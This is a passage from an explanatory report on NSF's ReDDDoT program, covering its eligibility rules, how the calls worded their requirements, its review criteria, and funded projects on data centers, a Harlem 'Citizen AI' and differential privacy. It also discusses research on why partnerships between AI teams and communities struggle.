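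- Companies, including small businesses, with strong capabilities in research or education and "a passion for innovation".
- Non-profits outside academia, such as museums, research laboratories, professional societies and community organizations. They had to be directly involved in research or education, or else "bring relevant expertise/perspectives".
- State, local and tribal governments, but only units "specifically dedicated to innovation, economic and/or workforce development".
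- Tribal nations that the federal government recognizes.

The phrase "expertise/perspectives" made the non-profit category broad. For example, a tenants' association with no research experience could qualify because its members had lived with facial recognition at the front door.

The limit on government units excluded some of the offices with the most at stake. A city's economic development agency could apply, but its emergency management office could not, even though disasters were a priority area. The emergency office could still join another applicant's team, much as officials from five parishes are working with Louisiana State University on its flood software.

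NSF appears to have dropped this limit in 2025. HigherGov's copy of the eligibility rules lists "State and Local Governments" without it. The copy keeps other details, including the rule on branch campuses, so HigherGov is unlikely to have just shortened the entry. Tribal nations remained eligible in their own right.

At least three of the 44 awards in the first round went to organizations other than universities: the Mozilla Foundation, the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center and the research institute Data & Society.

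### Four harder cases

Some applicants did not fit neatly into these categories. NSF (2024) dealt with several of them in its answers to applicants.

A foreign organization could not submit a proposal, but a US team could work with one under NSF's general rules. The project still had to focus on issues directly relevant to communities in the United States. NSF encouraged workshop organizers to consider inviting experts from "like-minded countries", and the grant could generally pay for their travel if their expertise was relevant and unique.

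Federal employees could take part but could not receive money from NSF. They needed a letter of collaboration, typically from a supervisor.

NSF allowed fiscally sponsored groups, which operate under the legal umbrella of an established charity, to lead projects. The sponsor had to have 501(c)(3) status (the usual federal tax exemption for charities), submit the proposal and receive the award. This mattered for small neighborhood groups, many of which have no tax-exempt status. A first-time NSF applicant might also have to register in the federal government's SAM.gov system before submitting a proposal. Registration is free but adds work for a group without a grants office.

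NSF set no limit on the number of proposals from a person or an organization, but anyone who was principal investigator on several had to propose distinct work in each.

The call is less clear about whether government staff could be investigators. It allows investigators from academic institutions, non-profits or companies but does not mention governments, although some government units could apply. This was probably an oversight, but a city agency would have been wise to check before naming an employee to lead a project.

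### Disciplines, sectors and affected people

NSF invited "multidisciplinary, multi-sector teams" in both calls and also wrote about engaging communities. A project can have a mix of disciplines, a mix of sectors or community engagement without having the other two.

A multidisciplinary team combines fields of knowledge, as a computer scientist, a lawyer and a philosopher from the same university would. Adding a software company would also make the team multi-sector, because it would then combine different kinds of organization. Neither arrangement guarantees contact with the people the technology will affect. If a project is about software that screens applications for housing benefits, engaging the affected community means involving people who apply for those benefits.

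The wording of the 2024 call varies a good deal in force. The table runs roughly from the firmest language to the weakest.

| What NSF wanted | Wording | Proposals covered |
|---|---|---|
| A collaboration plan of one to three pages | "must include" | Phase 2 |
| Several disciplines and expertise from several sectors | "required to be" | Phase 2 |
| A suitable team and plans to involve stakeholders | "will be factors in the merit review" | All |
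| A clear account of each partner's role | "is expected to" | All |
| Leaders with experience of responsible technology | "should include" | All |
| An explanation of how stakeholders will take part | "should", "as appropriate" | All |
| Inclusion, possibly through engagement with the people most affected | "are encouraged to", "could include" | All |

It is unclear how strictly NSF required multidisciplinary, multi-sector teams. The invitation looks like a condition, but NSF later told applicants that a project's scope should determine how many disciplines and sectors it needed. A small workshop could therefore justify a narrow team. A Phase 2 applicant had less flexibility because the call's language for Phase 2 was firmer, although "multi-sector expertise" might not have meant a formal partner from each sector.

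NSF's language on hearing from communities was generally weak, but it was more direct for organizers of $75,000 workshops than for teams seeking $1.5 million. NSF wrote that workshops "should include" participants with a broad range of expertise and experience, and it gave community perspectives as one example.

The collaboration plan had to describe how the partners would organize, nurture, monitor and sustain their joint work. NSF did not ask teams to state in the plan who would make final decisions, whether community partners would be paid, or who would own the data. A careful team would have covered these points anyway, but a schedule of monthly meetings could meet the formal requirement.

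### The three extra review questions

On top of its two standard criteria, NSF had reviewers consider three questions about every ReDDDoT proposal in 2024:

1. Does the project clearly address an area of need in responsible design, development and deployment?
2. Does the proposal include ways to share the results broadly across relevant disciplines and sectors?
3. Are the team's composition and expertise, and its plans to integrate relevant stakeholders, appropriate for the project's goals?

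The third question let reviewers mark down a proposal for facial recognition in public housing if it involved no tenants, even though NSF only encouraged such involvement. But "relevant stakeholders" could also mean companies or public agencies, and what was "appropriate" depended on the project. A team writing privacy software for other programmers might reasonably have argued that those programmers were its stakeholders.

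In 2024, NSF did not formally require applicants to engage with affected communities. It set no minimum number of community partners and did not reserve part of the budget for them. But if a project clearly affected a particular group, leaving that group out would have been a serious weakness in a competitive review.

### From "marginalized populations" to "all Americans"

The 2024 goal of empowering communities singled out disadvantaged and marginalized groups. In the synopsis posted by the University of Utah, the 2025 version of the goal refers to "all Americans". Siegel Family Endowment, one of the funders, had described the program's attention to marginalized communities as crucial.

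NSF had already used some universal language in the body of the 2024 call, which referred to empowering "all communities, to include" the same disadvantaged and marginalized groups. In the 2025 goal, NSF dropped the reference to taking part "in all stages" of a technology's development but kept the reference to the earliest stages of design.

A project with residents of a poor neighborhood would still have fit the 2025 goal, but applicants could no longer cite a goal that singled out such residents. There is no evidence on whether reviewers treated these projects differently as a result.

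### Data & Society and the neighbors of data centers

Data & Society used its two-year, $300,000 planning grant to study AI's effects on places that host data centers. Its partners were Mar Hicks and Jess Reia of the University of Virginia (UVA). According to *NSF Funds Project to Examine Social, Environmental Impacts of AI*, from the UVA School of Data Science, the team planned interviews, workshops and pilot studies with affected communities. It wanted to use their experience to develop a framework for assessing AI's impacts, including electronic waste and the use of land, energy and water, which get less attention than carbon emissions.

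Some of the work has reached the public. Tamara Kneese, who led the NSF project, co-wrote *Beyond Silicon Valley* (Kneese and Marrinan, 2025), which describes an online event that October where a journalist, an AI consultant and a community organizer discussed California's data centers. The organizer, from West Oakland, explained how residents had shaped a local plan to reduce air pollution. She also warned that other communities under the same state program had been less successful, partly because of funding cuts.

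A companion essay on Virginia by Lipstein and Kneese (2025) helps explain why communities find it hard to take part. Counties make many decisions about data centers, but a project in one county may need power lines through two other states, whose residents have no vote in that county. Developers often require local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may learn of a project only after it is approved.

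These essays are a useful account of local politics but weak evidence that the participatory method works. They draw mainly on public events, a site visit and conversations with activists, and they openly support groups opposing data centers. It is also unclear how much of the work NSF funded. Data & Society credited both the NSF grant and the Internet Society Foundation with supporting its research in this area, in an announcement republished by the Australian research center ADM+S (2025).

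The assessment framework seems unfinished. The UVA Environmental Institute announced that Kneese would join it for a year, starting in September 2026, to build on pilot studies in Virginia and California. She and her UVA colleagues plan to collect cases of communities negotiating with technology companies and turn them into a "playbook for community engagement". Data & Society's *The Hidden Costs of AI* reports that the institute has since extended its own research to Pennsylvania.

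### Columbia's project in Harlem

Columbia University is working with more than ten community organizations in Harlem on a "Citizen AI". NSF lists the Phase 2 grant at $1,447,662, running from October 2024 to September 2027. The partners will agree on local uses for AI and on what they expect of its privacy, safety, reliability and transparency. They will also help design teLLMe, a conversational tool based on a large language model and meant to help residents work out how and when New York should use AI. The researchers will study how people come to trust technology.

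Of the three projects, this one is meant to give communities the largest part in making a technology. How large that part is will depend on details that the award's public summary leaves out, such as which organizations are involved, whether the grant pays them, and what happens if they disagree with the engineers. The summary also assumes that AI can play "an integral role" in the city. Residents can discuss the conditions for using it, but it is less clear whether they could reject it. No results are known yet.

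### Privacy in AI training data

Georgetown University's joint project with Columbia and two other institutions deals with differential privacy in AI built for the public good. Organizations that build such AI often need personal data to train it. Differential privacy can protect the people in that data by adding random noise to a calculation, so that the result reveals little about any one person.

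Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A randomized program M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 3, the factor can be as large as 20. A smaller ε generally means more noise and a less accurate model. A model that predicts cancer could then miss more tumors, though patients' records would be better protected. Mathematics can describe this trade-off, but it can't determine what balance patients would accept.

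This is where the engagement comes in. According to NSF, the team will:

- observe and interview people at public interest technology organizations to find out where they face such decisions
- create and test ways for stakeholders to take part in them
- build software and communication tools that make the effects of differential privacy easier to see

Georgetown's share of the grant is $826,361. Rachel Cummings leads the Columbia part, according to Columbia University's *Enabling Participatory Privacy Protections for AI Training Data*.

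The summary names organizations as the subjects of the first step but does not specify whether the people whose data they hold will count as stakeholders in the second. Whether they are included will determine how participatory the project is. The project runs until September 2027, and no results are known.

### What gets in the way of partnerships

Two interview studies describe the problems such projects are likely to face. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked with AI teams on behalf of non-profits, international organizations or government services. Only two of their 14 projects had been deployed, although some of the others were still under way. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 26 researchers, most of them academics in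 richer countries. Both samples were small and not random, so the studies are better evidence of how partnerships fail than of how often they fail.

Many partnerships run into trouble early. One researcher told Majumdar and colleagues about waiting a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails. Another team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had, only to learn that the partner had never collected what the project needed. ReDDDoT's planning grants suit this problem well, because a team that found its partnership unworkable would have spent at most $300,000.

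Money is another common difficulty, because non-profit staff often have to fit a research project around their paid jobs. NSF made it possible to pay them, since a community organization could apply, supply an investigator or receive part of another applicant's grant. But NSF did not require teams to pay community partners, and a university could list several without budgeting anything for them.

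Even well-funded partners may have little influence over the project. The people Lin and colleagues interviewed often saw the goals of funders and AI teams take priority over their own. They wanted to be involved while the idea was first forming and to lead projects jointly. NSF encouraged early involvement and allowed joint leadership, but required neither.

NSF had also chosen the priority technologies before any community could comment on a particular project. Majumdar and colleagues report that a senior official welcomed a plan to use AI against poachers, while the rangers asked for better shoes and guns. A ReDDDoT team that heard the same request could have published it as a finding, but it probably could not have used an AI grant to buy the equipment.

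The program's rules did little to ease the pressure on academics to publish. A doctoral student may spend months getting a system to work for a non-profit while others in the field publish three papers a year. In its question about sharing results, NSF gave credit for reaching people outside academia, but universities decide whom they hire and promote.

NSF also set no special rules for data agreements, which university lawyers can take a long time to settle. The privacy project might help organizations that hold sensitive records, but only partly, because differential privacy limits what a finished model or statistic reveals and does not protect the raw files from the researchers who handle them.

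Keeping a system running after the research ends may be the hardest problem. Volunteers leave, and their replacements need training. In one wildlife project, the researchers gave conservation groups money to hire people for maintenance, but it did not work. NSF required Phase 2 teams to explain how they would sustain their collaboration, but its grants end after three years. A parish that comes to rely on Louisiana State University's flood software, for example, will need someone to update the data and fix the code after September 2027.
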